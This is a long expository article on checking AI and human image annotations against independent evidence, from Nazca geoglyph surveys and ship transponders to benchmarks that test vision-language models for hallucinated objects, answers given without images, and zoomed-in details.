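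A later diagnosis does not prove that the cancer was there on the day of the scan. In the study by Koch and colleagues, half the interval cancers were found more than 428 days after screening. In the study by Moshina and colleagues, reviewers could not see 19 of the cancers on the earlier images, and 17 of those were diagnosed more than a year later. Some of these tumours may have been too small to leave any trace, in which case neither the AI nor the radiologists overlooked anything. Even when the AI flags an area correctly, it may be predicting a cancer rather than detecting one, because tissue that is likely to become cancerous could look unusual before it contains a tumour.

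AI flags that no diagnosis confirms are harder to interpret. Doctors take a biopsy only if something makes them suspicious, so a woman with a slow-growing cancer that nobody looks for counts as healthy, and the AI's flag on her mammogram counts as a false alarm. Kelly and colleagues reduced this risk by replacing most women in their sample who had no later screen, but kept those aged 68 and over, who were leaving the programme. However, a clear result at the next screen also depends on people reading a mammogram, and they will miss a cancer that is still too faint for them to see three years later.

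Most unconfirmed AI flags are probably wrong. In *High risk score of breast cancer by artificial intelligence* (Martiniussen, Bergan and colleagues, 2026), two radiologists reviewed 120 mammograms from women who were not diagnosed with cancer in the following six years. Two AI systems had both given these mammograms risk scores in their top 5%. About 70% of the AI marks were on calcium deposits, which are common and usually harmless. The radiologists rated 76% of the mammograms as normal.

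The long wait also means the results reflect old equipment. Kelly and colleagues ran their AI alongside routine screening at two London services in 2023 and 2024, starting with thresholds based on data from about 2016. The AI flagged 11.3% of women at one service and 12.3% at the other, two to three times as many as the first human reader did. Newer X-ray machines were one likely cause, and the researchers had to raise the thresholds after about two weeks. Developers who retrain a model every few months cannot wait three years for each batch of labels, so confirmed diagnoses are more practical as a fixed test set than as a regular source of training data.

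## Satellite and aerial findings checked on the ground

A claim about a place is often easier to confirm than a claim about a patient, because someone can go and look. If a model reports an ancient wall in an aerial photograph, an archaeologist can visit the site within weeks. If the archaeologist finds the wall, it must have been there when the photograph was taken, whereas a tumour diagnosed after a scan may have developed since.

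Overhead images are hard to label. Most people rarely see the world from straight above, where they can see only the roof of a house and have to guess a wall's height from its shadow. Clouds hide parts of many satellite photographs. Radar works through cloud, but in widely used free radar images each pixel covers about 10 metres, so a 25-metre fishing boat is two or three pixels long. The areas are also huge and contain few targets, which tends to make people less willing to report one.

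Besides visiting the site, a checker can look for a sharper image or one from another date, or consult a record made independently of the image, such as a ship's transponder data. The choice depends partly on how long the evidence lasts. A desert drawing may survive for 2,000 years, but crews clear earthquake rubble within months, and a ship at 10 knots moves about 300 metres in a minute.

### The search for Nazca geoglyphs

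The Nazca desert in Peru is famous for geoglyphs, pictures people made on the ground about 2,000 years ago by clearing or piling up stones. The best known are giant line drawings of animals. Others, called relief-type geoglyphs, are only about 10 metres long and show people, llamas and severed heads in patches of light and dark stone.

*Nazca Ghost Glyphs* (Archaeology Magazine, 2025) reports that archaeologists discovered about 1.5 of these pictures a year from the 1940s to the early 2000s, and 18.7 a year between 2004 and 2020, when they had high-resolution aerial images. By 2020 they knew of about 430 figurative geoglyphs, meaning ones that depict something.

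Masato Sakai, an archaeologist at Yamagata University in Japan, then led a search with AI. *Accelerated Discovery of Nasca Geoglyphs Guided by AI* (2024), from the German Aerospace Center (DLR), describes aerial photographs covering more than 600 square kilometres at 10 centimetres per pixel. A 10-metre figure is therefore about 100 pixels long, which is plenty for a person to recognise a clear drawing. But erosion and weak contrast with the mottled desert make the figures hard to see, according to Thorpe's *How hundreds of mysterious Nasca lines have been uncovered* (2026). The photographs also contained some 60 billion pixels, far too many to look through.

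The researchers had only a few hundred known geoglyphs to use as training examples. They therefore started with a model already trained on ordinary photographs and divided each geoglyph into smaller pieces to get more examples, according to heise online's *AI-assisted survey discovers hundreds of new Nazca geoglyphs*. The model estimated the probability that each part of the desert contained a geoglyph. Archaeologists looked at photographs of the most promising places, kept the likely candidates and visited some of them, using drones for a closer view.

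| Stage of the search | Number |
|---|---|
| Places the AI suggested | 47,410 |
| Candidates the archaeologists kept | 1,309 |
| Candidates the team visited | 341 |
| New figures the AI had suggested individually | 178 |
| New figures in a group the AI had suggested | 66 |
| New figures at places the AI had not suggested | 59 |

The first count comes from heise online. The next two come from Yamagata University's *AI-accelerated Nazca survey nearly doubles the number of known figurative geoglyphs* (2024), which reports 968 candidates still unvisited. Kowatek's *AI discovers hundreds of ancient Nazca drawings in Peruvian desert* gives the split of the 303 new figures. The last 59 are the remainder, which Sakai and colleagues (2024) map in their journal article on the survey as finds made on foot where the AI had predicted nothing.

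#### A low yield that was still worth having

The archaeologists discarded about 35 of every 36 AI suggestions after looking at the photographs. If each of the 178 individually suggested figures came from one candidate, about half of the 341 visits confirmed the AI's suggestion. Assuming the visited candidates were typical, the team screened about 12,300 suggestions to find those 341, or roughly 70 for each individually suggested figure it confirmed.

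The AI's suggestions are a great improvement on searching the desert at random, even though their false-alarm rate of almost 99% would be disastrous in photo captions. About one suggestion in 70 contains a geoglyph. The area contains about 6 million squares of 10 by 10 metres, and Yamagata University estimates that it has more than 1,000 relief-type geoglyphs. If there are about 1,000, a randomly chosen square has about one chance in 6,000 of containing one.

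Kowatek reports that the researchers still spent more than 2,600 hours inspecting photographs and sites, or nearly nine hours for each new figure, although part of that time went into candidates they had yet to visit. The researchers estimated that the AI made the screening 50 times faster by ruling out 98% of the imagery. In *Peru's Nasca Lines*, Sakai told Ávalos that searching the whole plain by eye would have taken more than five years.

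Rejecting a true suggestion is also much worse here than accepting a false one, which wastes a visit. Farming, building and floods are destroying geoglyphs, so a rejected figure may be lost for good. It therefore made sense to tolerate many false alarms, as long as people checked each suggestion before adding it to the map.

#### Were these figures that people could not see?

The survey found hundreds of figures that earlier searches had missed, but it does not show that the AI can see things in aerial photographs that people can't. The archaeologists visited a suggested place only after someone had looked at the photograph and judged it promising, so a figure usually had to be at least partly visible to a person before the team could confirm it.

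The new figures are better evidence that people fail to find things they could recognise. Yamagata University's researchers had discovered 318 of the earlier figures using satellites, aircraft and drones, so they knew what to look for. But nobody had closely inspected every photograph. Some of the figures the AI found may have been in photographs that people had searched and misread, and others in photographs that nobody had searched. In either case, archaeologists could recognise the figures once told where to look.

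The 59 figures found on foot show that the AI missed some. They make up 19% of the new finds, but that isn't the AI's overall miss rate, because the team went mainly to places where the AI had suggested something. In an article carried by Kowatek, Karsten Lambers, an archaeologist at Leiden University, says the method is more likely to find the more visible geoglyphs than the difficult ones that probably remain. The training examples were all figures that people had already found, so a model trained on them might well miss some of the same kinds of figures that people miss.

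The field survey does not show how many real figures the archaeologists wrongly rejected, because it was designed to check the suggestions they had kept. They discarded 46,101 others. If only 1% of those were real, they would include 461 figures, more than people had found before the AI search began. The true share could also be close to zero. Visiting a few hundred discarded locations chosen at random would give a rough estimate, though it would require long walks and most of the locations probably have no figures.

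Checking a figure on the ground still depends on human judgement. According to heise online, the figures can be hard to recognise even in drone photographs until someone draws in the outlines. An archaeologist who arrives expecting a llama may see one in an ambiguous patch of stones. On site, however, the team can examine whether somebody cleared or piled up the stones, which the aerial photograph may not show.

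#### Walking the whole trail

In 2023 and 2024 the team chose trails already known to have geoglyphs beside them and surveyed these trails in full. Yamagata University's *ナスカ地上絵、AI 支援の調査で 248 点新発見* (2025), a Japanese announcement, reports 248 new geoglyphs, of which 160 were figurative. This raised the number of known figurative geoglyphs to 893, with more than 500 AI candidates still unvisited. (The 2024 study had forecast at least 248 further figurative finds among the AI's candidates. The matching number is a coincidence, since the later count includes geometric designs.)

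Walking a whole trail measures misses better than visiting only flagged places, because the surveyors also cover ground that neither the AI nor the archaeologists had picked out. If the team recorded which finds the AI had suggested and which of those suggestions people had discarded, it could calculate miss rates for both the AI and the people along these trails. The announcement does not break down the 248 finds this way, so the total doesn't show how many of the candidates were real. Any miss rates from these trails might not apply elsewhere, because the team chose trails where it already knew there were geoglyphs.

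### What the view from above leaves out

Some objects are large enough to see from space but lack the feature that would make them stand out. *Over 20,000 precolonial earthworks in the Southwest Amazonia* describes ancient enclosures that typically cover 0.35 to 14 hectares. Laser scans of ground height showed that enclosures with banks but no ditches were much more common than expected. Satellite images had rarely revealed them. An annotator with only a satellite image would probably have rejected a true claim that such a bank was there, however large it was.

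A closer image can settle some of these cases without a visit. In *Multiscale anthropogenic feature detection in the Argentinian Andes*, a program searched satellite images for walled enclosures, and people checked and corrected the results, for a final count of 552 features. Drone photographs then helped the researchers identify terraces and water channels where the satellite images were too unclear to interpret by eye.

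When people assess building damage from images, the camera angle can matter more than the sharpness. An earthquake may crush the ground floor of a house but leave the roof in one piece, so the house looks intact from straight above. After the 2010 earthquake in Haiti, hundreds of volunteers mapped destroyed buildings from aerial images. *Validating Assessments of Seismic Damage Made from Remote Sensing* (Booth, Saito and colleagues, 2011) compared such assessments with angled photographs and ground inspections, and found that the vertical images led people to underestimate the damage.

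Annotators with only the overhead photograph would probably all reject a correct report that one storey of the building had been crushed, and enlarging the image of the roof would not help them. Someone standing in the street could tell within seconds whether the report was correct, provided they arrived before an aftershock or a demolition crew changed the building.

### Ships matched to their transponders

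Many ships carry a transponder that regularly broadcasts their identity, position, speed and course through the Automatic Identification System (AIS). These broadcasts are independent of radar images, so they can confirm that a bright dot in a radar image of the sea is a ship. Nobody can check every dot in person, and a ship would have moved by the time anyone arrived.

The image and the broadcast rarely come from exactly the same moment. Suppose a ship sends its position four minutes before a satellite passes and again six minutes after. A researcher can estimate where the ship was when the image was taken, then look near that point for a radar detection of about the right length. In crowded waters several ships may fit, so a program has to compare the possible pairings and choose the most probable.

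In *Satellite mapping reveals extensive industrial activity at sea*, Paolo, Kroodsma and colleagues (2024) compared vessels they detected in satellite images from 2017 to 2021 with AIS records. The images covered the coastal waters where most industrial activity at sea takes place. Between 72% and 76% of the industrial fishing vessels did not appear in public tracking data, compared with 21% to 30% of transport and energy vessels.

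A match is strong evidence that a detection is real, but the lack of one is much weaker evidence that it is false, because real ships can go unrecorded. The crew may have switched off the transponder, the law may not require one, or receivers may have lost the ship's signal among many others. A developer who had used the public AIS records as reference labels would have counted roughly three quarters of the fishing vessels in this study as false detections, even with a perfect detector.

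The missing records were also unevenly distributed. Public tracking data suggested similar amounts of fishing in Asian and European waters, but about 70% of the fishing vessels that Paolo and colleagues mapped were in Asia and only about 10% were in Europe. A model penalised for every unmatched detection could therefore learn to stop reporting fishing boats in waters where they seldom broadcast their positions.

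An unmatched detection may not be a ship, because rocks, icebergs, oil platforms and stray radar echoes can also produce bright spots. Images from other dates help rule out rocks and platforms, which will still be in the same place a month later. Any false detections the researchers failed to remove would count as untracked ships and raise the estimated share of untracked vessels.

Researchers can also use AIS records to find ships that a detector missed. If a transponder places a ship in clear view of the satellite and the detector finds nothing there, the detector very probably missed it. Sensitivity measured this way applies only to ships that broadcast. Small boats are less likely to carry a transponder and are harder to see on radar, so a detector's sensitivity for all vessels is probably lower than its sensitivity for tracked ones.

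### Volcanoes on Venus

In the early 1990s the Magellan spacecraft mapped Venus by radar and returned about 30,000 images. Planetary geologists wanted to catalogue the planet's small volcanoes, which may number up to a million, and computer scientists set out to train a program to find them. The program needed labelled examples, but nobody could visit Venus to check the labels, and Magellan's images were the sharpest available.

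The geologists recorded how confident they were in each label. The first category meant at least a 98% chance that a feature was a volcano, and they used it when they could see a pit at the summit, a circular outline, and one bright and one dark flank. They used the second and third categories, about 80% and 60%, when some of these signs were missing or unclear, and the fourth, about 50%, when they could see only a pit. Ten features in the first category and ten in the third would therefore count as about 16 volcanoes.

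The geologists often disagreed about which features to mark and how to categorize them, and a geologist who labelled an image twice did not always give the same labels. Smyth, Fayyad and colleagues (1995), in *Inferring Ground Truth from Subjective Labelling of Venus Images*, treated every label as an uncertain opinion and estimated each geologist's reliability from the pattern of agreement. Allowing for labelling errors considerably changed the measured performance of both the geologists and the program.

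It was a sensible approach, and a fairer test of the program than treating one geologist's labels as the truth. But the percentages were still the geologists' judgement. No one has checked whether 98 of 100 features in the first category really are volcanoes. Only sharper images from a later spacecraft could settle that, or confirm any volcano the program found that was too faint for the geologists to notice.

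## Tests that catch models describing what is not there

A researcher can erase an object from a photograph and ask a model whether it is still there. If the model reports the object, it is wrong, whatever an annotator thinks. Claims about volcanoes on Venus can't be checked with this certainty, because nobody can go there to look. Tests with erased objects are the best evidence for trusting annotators, because they show how often models make confident false claims.

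### Photographs with one part removed

For *MissingBench-Verified*, Luo, Guo and colleagues (2026) made 452 edited pictures from 175 photographs, removing from each one part that the object needs to work, such as a kettle's spout, a bicycle's handlebar or an aircraft's tail fin. They used an AI image editor for 64% of the pictures and a manual eraser tool for the rest. The edited pictures conflict with what a model has learned about the objects, for example that kettles have spouts.

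The researchers showed nine models one edited picture at a time and asked whether the part was clearly visible, visible but hard to see, or not visible. They asked the same question about the unedited originals to check that each model knew the part and could see it at that size. They then repeated the test on the edited pictures, adding a made-up object detector report that correctly listed the part as "NOT DETECTED". The scores date from October 2026.

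| Correct answers | Originals | Edited | Edited, report before the question | Edited, report after a first answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 97% | 70% | 75% | 76% |
| Qwen3.8 Omni Flash | 97% | 60% | 64% | 76% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 98% | 54% | 55% | 62% |
| Grok 4.7 | 94% | 50% | 61% | 64% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 100% | 47% | 52% | 63% |
| GLM 5.3 FlashX | 98% | 46% | 57% | 62% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 97% | 45% | 56% | 75% |
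| GPT-6 Luna | 99% | 43% | 53% | 60% |
| MiMo v2.6 Pro | 96% | 40% | 47% | 58% |
| Three annotators | 100% | 98% | – | – |

When the models were wrong, they answered "clearly visible" more often than "hard to see". All nine models failed on the same 73 pictures. When the researchers asked five of the models to list every part they could see, the models still listed the removed part for 20–49% of the edited pictures, so naming the part in the question was not the main cause of the errors.

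The annotators' 98% is partly a result of how the test was made. They saw the originals and edited pictures in random order, without knowing which were which. The researchers re-edited a picture if two of the three annotators still saw the part in the edited version, could not find it in the original, or found the editing obvious. But only 21 pictures were re-edited, so the annotators would probably have scored above 90% anyway. Traces of editing may also have helped them, since they rated the edited pictures as looking more edited (2.8 out of 5, against 1.4 for the originals).

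If an annotator says an ordinary object lacks a part and a model says the part is clearly visible, these results are strong evidence that the annotator is right. They don't show who is right about a faint detail, because the researchers kept only pictures that people could judge.

#### Why the detector's report helped only partly

The report raised the average score from 51% to 58% when it came before the question, and to 66% when it came after a first answer. Even then, the models kept between 44% and 85% of their initial wrong answers.

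Some distrust of detectors is reasonable. Luo and colleagues ran three real detectors on the same pictures. The best, OWLv2, did not detect the part in 26% of the pictures edited to remove it, but also missed it in 14% of the originals. If a part is equally likely to be present or absent, a "not detected" from OWLv2 raises the chance that it is absent to only about 65%.

The problem may also lie in how a model gets from the image to an answer. Luo and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the internal activity of a smaller model, Qwen3-VL-8B, to tell edited pictures from originals. The classifier reached an AUC of about 0.9, although the model itself recognised only 29% of the missing parts after reasoning about them. Perhaps the model detects that the spout is gone but still answers based on what kettles usually look like. But they could not rule out that the classifier was detecting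 traces of the editing instead.

The improvement also does not show that the models looked more carefully, because the report was always true and a model could have scored 100% by repeating it. Nobody tested whether a false report would persuade the models that a visible part was missing.

### Searching for photographs that mislead a model

Editing images leaves traces and takes work. *DASH* (Augustin, Neuhaus and Hein, 2025) instead searched billions of web images for real photographs in which a model reports an object that isn't there.

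For each of 380 objects, the researchers had a language model write 50 descriptions of scenes that might suggest the object without containing it. In one version, they searched for photographs using these descriptions directly. In the other, an image generator turned each description into a picture and adjusted it until the model being tested said the object was present and a detector found no such object. The researchers then looked for real photographs resembling that picture. Whenever a photograph fooled the model, they checked whether similar ones did too, to separate systematic errors from isolated ones.

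Tests of three models found about 950,000 photographs, in 19,000 groups, in which a model reported an object that was not there. Some of these errors made sense, such as reporting a water cannon in pictures of fireboats, but others did not. One model reported a leopard in photographs of beads, and another reported a dam in pictures of cartoon frogs.

Since nobody had removed anything from these photographs, Augustin and colleagues had to verify that the objects were absent. They ran the object detector OWLv2 and discarded any photograph in which it gave the object a score of 10% or more. This discarded many usable photographs but let through few that contained the object. People then checked 3,800 of the photographs in which PaliGemma had reported the object. The object was present in 5.2% of them, and its presence was ambiguous in another 7.8%.

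They also checked 137 of PaliGemma's answers that the POPE benchmark had counted as hallucinations. The object was there in 25.5% of these, and another 22.6% were ambiguous. For InternVL2.5-26B on POPE's adversarial version, at most 9% of the alleged hallucinations were false rejections. A method that looks for objects in unlikely places, such as a leopard in a photograph of beads, avoids most of this problem because the object is rarely there to be missed. It still relies on a detector and on people's eyesight.

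The researchers also built a benchmark, DASH-B, from 1,341 photographs in which two other models had reported an object that two people agreed was absent. PaliGemma 2 correctly answered "no" for only 41% of them, compared with 97% of the POPE questions whose correct answer is "no". GPT-4o-mini did best of the four models in the main comparison, with 77%. These models are now old, and the photographs were chosen because they were misleading, so the scores are weak evidence of how often a current model invents objects in ordinary use.

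### Questions about images that were never sent

The simplest way to be sure that an object is absent is to send no image. In *MIRAGE*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) asked models 200 questions, such as what type of fracture an X-ray showed, without attaching any images. The models, which included GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, confidently described visual details more than 60% of the time on average. With extra instructions of the kind that benchmarks often use, most did so 90–100% of the time. The invented details included number plates and expiry dates. When the researchers repeatedly asked Gemini 3 Pro for diagnoses based on missing medical images, it named diseases more often than it reported a normal result or no diagnosis. Heart attacks and melanoma were among the common answers.

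Newer models do not always do better on these tests. OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes a test that asked models questions about scientific charts after the charts had been removed. GPT-5.1 Thinking tried to answer 34% of the time, and its successor, GPT-5.2 Thinking, 54%. The newer model's rate rose to 89% when the prompt demanded a strict format, such as a single whole number. OpenAI attributes this increase to the model prioritizing the format over reporting that the chart was missing.

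Models often answer questions about an image correctly without seeing it. Asadi and colleagues found that four leading models kept on average 70–80% of their usual accuracy on six benchmarks when the images were missing. Some of these correct answers are luck, since random guessing gets about half of yes/no questions right, but the questions also contain clues to the answers. The researchers trained a small text-only language model on questions and answers about chest X-rays. On new questions from the same benchmark, it beat the leading vision-language models, and it beat radiologists by more than 10% on average. Its written explanations were sometimes indistinguishable from the reference ones.

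GPT-5.1 scored lower when researchers told it that the image was missing and that it should guess than when they left the image out without telling it. A tester who relies on asking the model to guess will therefore underestimate how many questions it can answer from the text.

Asadi and colleagues suggest removing every question that any of the models under comparison answers correctly without the image. This removed about three quarters of the questions in three benchmarks. On one benchmark of microscope images, GPT-5.1's score fell from 61.5% to 15.4%, below the 20% expected from random guessing among five options. The lower score understates how well the model sees, because the method also removes questions that a model got right by luck. The remaining questions are useful for comparing the models with each other, as the researchers intended, but not for measuring how well any of them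 sees.

### Swapping one patient's scan for another's

A model may behave differently when it has no image, so a stricter test gives it the wrong one. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) compares models' answers to medical questions when they are given the right image, a plain grey image or a random image from the same benchmark. Cohere Labs' article about the results, *When AI Doctors "See" What Isn't There*, describes a question about whether a patient's liver was normal, for which the researchers replaced the abdominal scan with a chest X-ray. One model wrote that a chest X-ray is unsuitable for judging the liver, but still described the liver as normal.

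The test compared three versions of Qwen2.5-VL-7B. The version the researchers trained further on medical images, with rewards for correct answers, was the most accurate, at 58.8%. But it changed its answer for only 39.8% of the swapped images, compared with 48.2% for the original model. This kind of training can encourage guessing because it rewards a correct answer equally whether the model looked at the image or guessed.

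An unchanged answer is not always a guess, though, since two patients may both have normal livers. To account for this, Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image*, asked yes/no questions about findings on chest X-rays and then swapped each X-ray in two ways. They replaced it with one from a patient for whom the correct answer was the same and, separately, with one from a patient for whom it was the opposite. A perfect system would always keep its answer after the first swap and always change it after the second.

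| Share of originally correct answers that changed | Same correct answer | Opposite correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-26B | 22% | 54% |
| MedGemma-1.5-4B | 24% | 54% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 26% | 48% |
| Mistral-Small-4-119B | 14% | 15% |
| LLaVA-Med-7B | 0% | 0% |

The first three models used the X-ray, but they kept about half of their correct answers when those answers had become wrong. Mistral's answers changed about equally often whether or not they had become wrong, so they did not depend on the finding. LLaVA-Med answered "yes" to every question, which gave it a perfect score on a set of 80 X-rays that all contained the finding in question. Three radiologists scored between 59% and 81% on that set. On a balanced set of 200, the two radiologists who took part scored 82% and 86%, and no system scored above 73%.

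The "correct" answers came mostly from radiologists' reports, so a swap could be misleading if the radiologists had missed a finding. But we can see that LLaVA-Med gives the same answer to every image without knowing which answer is correct. Some models also handled an obviously wrong image well. Given a photograph of a cat, Gemma usually replied that it could not answer "because there is no chest".

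#### Confidence is a poor guide

*Rethinking Closed-Ended Medical VLM Evaluation* (2026) measured how much probability models gave to their yes/no answers about medical images. The models were more confident with a random wrong image, averaging 90%, than with a black image or no image, where the average was around 79%.

Lotfinia and colleagues covered the part of each X-ray where a radiologist had marked the finding, then compared the correct answers that changed with those that did not. Qwen3-VL-32B's average confidence had been 82% for the answers that depended on the marked area and 94% for the others. The other systems that used the image showed the same pattern. This may be partly because less confident answers are easier to change. Either way, selecting the most confident claims would not isolate the ones that came from looking at the finding.

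### Testing a claim that the annotator cannot check

An annotator who cannot see a detail can still test whether the model's description of it depends on the image. Suppose a model reports a cat in a window that looks completely dark to the annotator. The annotator can ask the question again without the photograph, or with a photograph of another house. If the model confidently describes the same cat, the first description probably did not depend on the photograph. *Mirage Probes* (2026) points out that an annotator cannot tell from the first answer alone whether the description depended on the photograph.

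A model's answers can vary even when the image and question stay the same. When Luo and colleagues asked the same question about the same edited pictures twice, between 5% and 23% of a model's answers switched between "not visible" and one of the other options. The annotator should therefore ask several times with each image and compare how often the cat appears in the answers.

Covering only the window is a more precise test, but harder to interpret. The patch itself may change the model's answer, so the annotator should also try a patch of the same size elsewhere. In Lotfinia and colleagues' X-rays, covering the marked area changed 17–34% of the correct answers from the three models that used the image, while a patch in a far corner changed 3–10%. An unchanged answer doesn't prove that the model ignored the image, because there may also be evidence outside the patch. Two radiologists, who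 were certainly looking at the covered X-rays, changed only 38% and 13% of their own correct answers.

Suppose a model describes a cat in a dark window. If the cat disappears from the description when the window is covered, the model was probably responding to something in the window, but it may have mistaken a curtain for a cat. Covering the window hides the curtain too, so the false claim would pass this test. A better test compares images that look alike but have different correct answers, as *Do Medical Vision Language Models Actually See?* (2026) does with medical scans. In this example, one of the images should show a curtain in the same dark window.

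A claim that the model repeats after the image is swapped may still be true by luck. The swap shows only that the model's report adds nothing to what the annotator could have guessed without the photograph. In the retinal study, the ophthalmologists saw no difference between men's and women's photographs. Swapping the images could have shown that the model was using them, but not that its answers were right.

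## Zooming in: crops for annotators and for models

Suppose a photograph is 4,000 pixels wide and the annotator's software shows it in a window 1,000 pixels wide. Each screen pixel then covers 16 pixels in the file, and 20-pixel-tall digits on a street sign shrink to 5 pixels. An annotator who doesn't zoom in cannot read the sign and may reject a model's true claim that the sign reads 40. A model that cuts the photograph into full-size tiles still gets 20-pixel digits, so it may read the sign easily.

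This kind of false rejection should be the easiest to prevent, because the detail the annotator missed is in the file. The annotator only needs a crop, a piece cut from the original and shown at full size or larger, and models use crops too.

### How models zoom

Many models also start with a shrunken copy of the photograph, which saves computation. *ViRA* (2026) describes one such setup. With a budget of one million pixels, a photograph of 4,000 by 3,000 pixels shrinks to about 1,150 by 870, and the 20-pixel letters to under 6. The model can then call a crop tool by giving the corners of a box. The tool cuts that region from the original file and enlarges it to fill the budget, by up to four times per side. When the model zooms in on part of an earlier crop, the tool cuts from the original again, so repeated zooming doesn't reduce sharpness.

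The model still has to choose where to crop, and the detail may not be visible in the view it chooses from. The system in *Visual Parallel Search* (2026) instead covers the whole picture in tiles, examines many of them at once in light of the question, and zooms in further where necessary. In 14 of 15 comparisons, it had higher average accuracy than a system that only zooms in, and smaller models gained more from it.

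The older tests of this skill are V\*, a 2023 set of 191 questions about small details, and HR-Bench, which has 200 questions about very large photographs in 4K and 8K versions. Small models now do well on both. In *ZoomGain*, Shen, He and colleagues (2026) trained a 9-billion-parameter model that, without a crop tool, scored 93% on V\*, 90% on HR-Bench 4K and 86% on HR-Bench 8K. Some of the questions are also easy to guess. Two small models correctly answered a V\* question about which cartoon character is on a clock (Mickey Mouse) without seeing the image or the answer options.

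### Questions made from what only the crop shows

Shen and colleagues wanted harder questions, but people are slow to write them, and models that look at a whole photograph overlook the details worth asking about. The same models can often recognise those details in a crop. ZoomGain uses this difference to produce questions automatically:

1. One model describes the whole photograph. Another reads the description and picks objects to ask about, such as "the dark-shirted runner on the right yellow line".
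2. Three models each draw a box around the object. The program keeps the object only if each model draws exactly one box and every pair of boxes overlaps by at least 0.5 (the area they share, divided by the total area they cover). It then widens the box and cuts out the region.
3. A model describes the region twice, in separate sessions. The first time it gets the full photograph with the region outlined, and the second time only the enlarged crop.
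4. Another model lists the details that are clear only in the second description and turns one into a question. The runner's shoes, for example, had no clear colour in the full view but were red in the crop.
5. Two models answer the question ten times each from the crop. The question survives if each gives the expected answer at least six times.
6. Three models answer it ten times each without an image. The program drops the question if all three are right at least three times.

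For multiple-choice questions, the program also collects tempting wrong answers from other objects in the photograph, the guesses made without it, and mistakes models made when given the full photograph.

The program produced 23,610 questions from 12,000 photographs. Two people selected 1,000 of these questions for a benchmark, ZoomGainBench. They could accept or reject each question but not edit it. The best of 28 models, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 61.08 out of 100, and only five models scored above 50. When an object took up less than 0.4% of the photograph, average accuracy was 29%.

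Shen and colleagues also gave four of the models the crop:

| Score on ZoomGainBench | Full photograph | Photograph and crop | Crop alone, with a simpler question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 30 | 74 | 83 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 32 | 80 | 91 |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 38 | 84 | 91 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 46 | 90 | 94 |

Showing a model where to look helped much less than enlarging the region. A red box around the right region of the full photograph raised Qwen3.5-9B's score from 32 to 41, and adding the crop raised it to 80. In the laboratory letter searches, boxes alone prevented many of people's repeated misses, but people could already make out those letters without enlargement.

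Most of the models' wrong choices were plausible guesses. Of the wrong options they chose, 71.7% were wrong answers that other models had given from the full photograph, compared with the 54.5% expected if they had picked wrong options at random. For example, when asked about a logo on a hockey player's trousers, nearly all the models named Bauer, a hockey equipment maker, but the logo was the National Hockey League's.

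Labels made from crops can also train a model to recognize more details in full images. After training on 9,000 ZoomGain examples, Qwen3.5-9B's average on 13 other benchmarks rose from 59.8 to 66.1, slightly above the average of a 397-billion-parameter model from the same family. In a separate test with the region outlined, its accuracy on details in the full photograph rose from 43% to 58%, while its accuracy on the crops barely changed. In this kind of training, the supervisor has a better view than the model being trained, so no annotator has to notice the detail first.

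#### What the models' agreement proves

No person wrote the reference answers in ZoomGainBench, so their accuracy depends largely on step 5. If each of the two checking models has a 10% chance of repeating a mistake by the model that describes the crops, independently of the other checker, only 1% of wrong answers get through. If the checkers always repeat that model's mistakes, every wrong answer gets through.

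The hockey logo shows that models share mistakes. The more often a wrong answer had come up while the researchers were building the benchmark, the more often other models chose it, from 18% of the time for the rarest mistakes to 46% for the most common. Models made those mistakes on the full photograph. They presumably make fewer on a crop, but the remaining mistakes could be just as widely shared. GLM-5.3-Flash's score of 94 with the crop suggests that few reference answers are wrong, unless it misreads the same crops as the models that checked those answers. The two human reviewers provide a different kind of check, since their mistakes are less likely to match the models'.

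The checks also remove any question about a detail that a person can read in the crop but the checking models can't. ZoomGain therefore replaces the annotators' blind spots with those of the models. The filter for guessable questions is lenient, because it keeps a question that two models always guess correctly if the third rarely does.

### Whether zooming makes people more accurate

Digital pathology is a good source of evidence about people. Pathologists diagnose disease from scanned tissue slides that are far too large to view in full detail at once, and the viewing software can record every zoom.

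*Characterizing Diagnostic Search Patterns in Digital Breast Pathology* (Mercan, Shapiro and colleagues, 2017) compared the diagnoses of 87 pathologists, who each read 60 slides, with those of an expert panel. The pathologists' average zoom level was 7.9 when their diagnosis was less severe than the panel's, 8.9 when it matched and 9.9 when it was more severe.

These figures may reflect how hard the slides were, since a pathologist probably zooms in further on a puzzling slide and is also more likely to misdiagnose it. Another explanation is that zooming too little makes people miss disease and zooming too much makes them imagine it. The slides with early cancers confined to the milk ducts fit the first explanation better, because pathologists who got these wrong had zoomed in further than those who got them right, whether their diagnosis was too mild or too severe.

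A later eye-tracking study, *More scanning, but not zooming, is associated with diagnostic accuracy* (Drew, Lavelle and colleagues, 2021), found no benefit from extra zooming. Its 88 pathologists, most of them trainees, diagnosed about 44% of a difficult set of slides correctly. Those who moved their gaze across the tissue faster were right somewhat more often. Accuracy was not reliably related to how often they changed the zoom, how far they zoomed in on average or how long they took. But all of them could zoom as much as they liked, and many abnormalities are impossible to diagnose at low magnification, so the result doesn't mean that they could have managed without zooming.

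Unlike those two studies, *Effects of magnification modes and location cues on visual inspection performance* (Lee, Man and Chan, 2019) assigned people to different zoom levels. In it, 28 students used an on-screen magnifier to look for an X among 1,500 other letters, with no time limit. They missed 35% of the targets at two times magnification and 51% at three times, though the letters were legible at both. They never reported an X that wasn't there.

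At three times magnification, a window of the same size shows less than half the area it shows at two times, so students had to move it more than twice as much to cover the whole picture. They did not take significantly longer, which suggests that they searched less of the picture. When they missed a target, they had searched for nearly five minutes on average before giving up, and those who stopped sooner missed more. Markers meant to help them keep track of where they were in the picture made no significant difference.

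An annotator who checks a 4,000-pixel photograph at full size in a 1,000-pixel window has the same problem, because they have to view 16 separate areas to cover the picture. An annotator paid by the item has little reason to view them all. Zooming is therefore much more useful for checking a claim about a particular place than for finding what a description left out.

#### What people still miss at full magnification

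Even specialists who can zoom freely overlook small things. In *Impact of Deep Learning Assistance on the Histopathologic Review of Lymph Nodes*, six pathologists looked for breast cancer that had spread to lymph nodes. Working alone, they found 83% of the micrometastases (very small tumour deposits). When software outlined suspicious regions, they found 91% and took about half as long, 61 seconds per image instead of 116.

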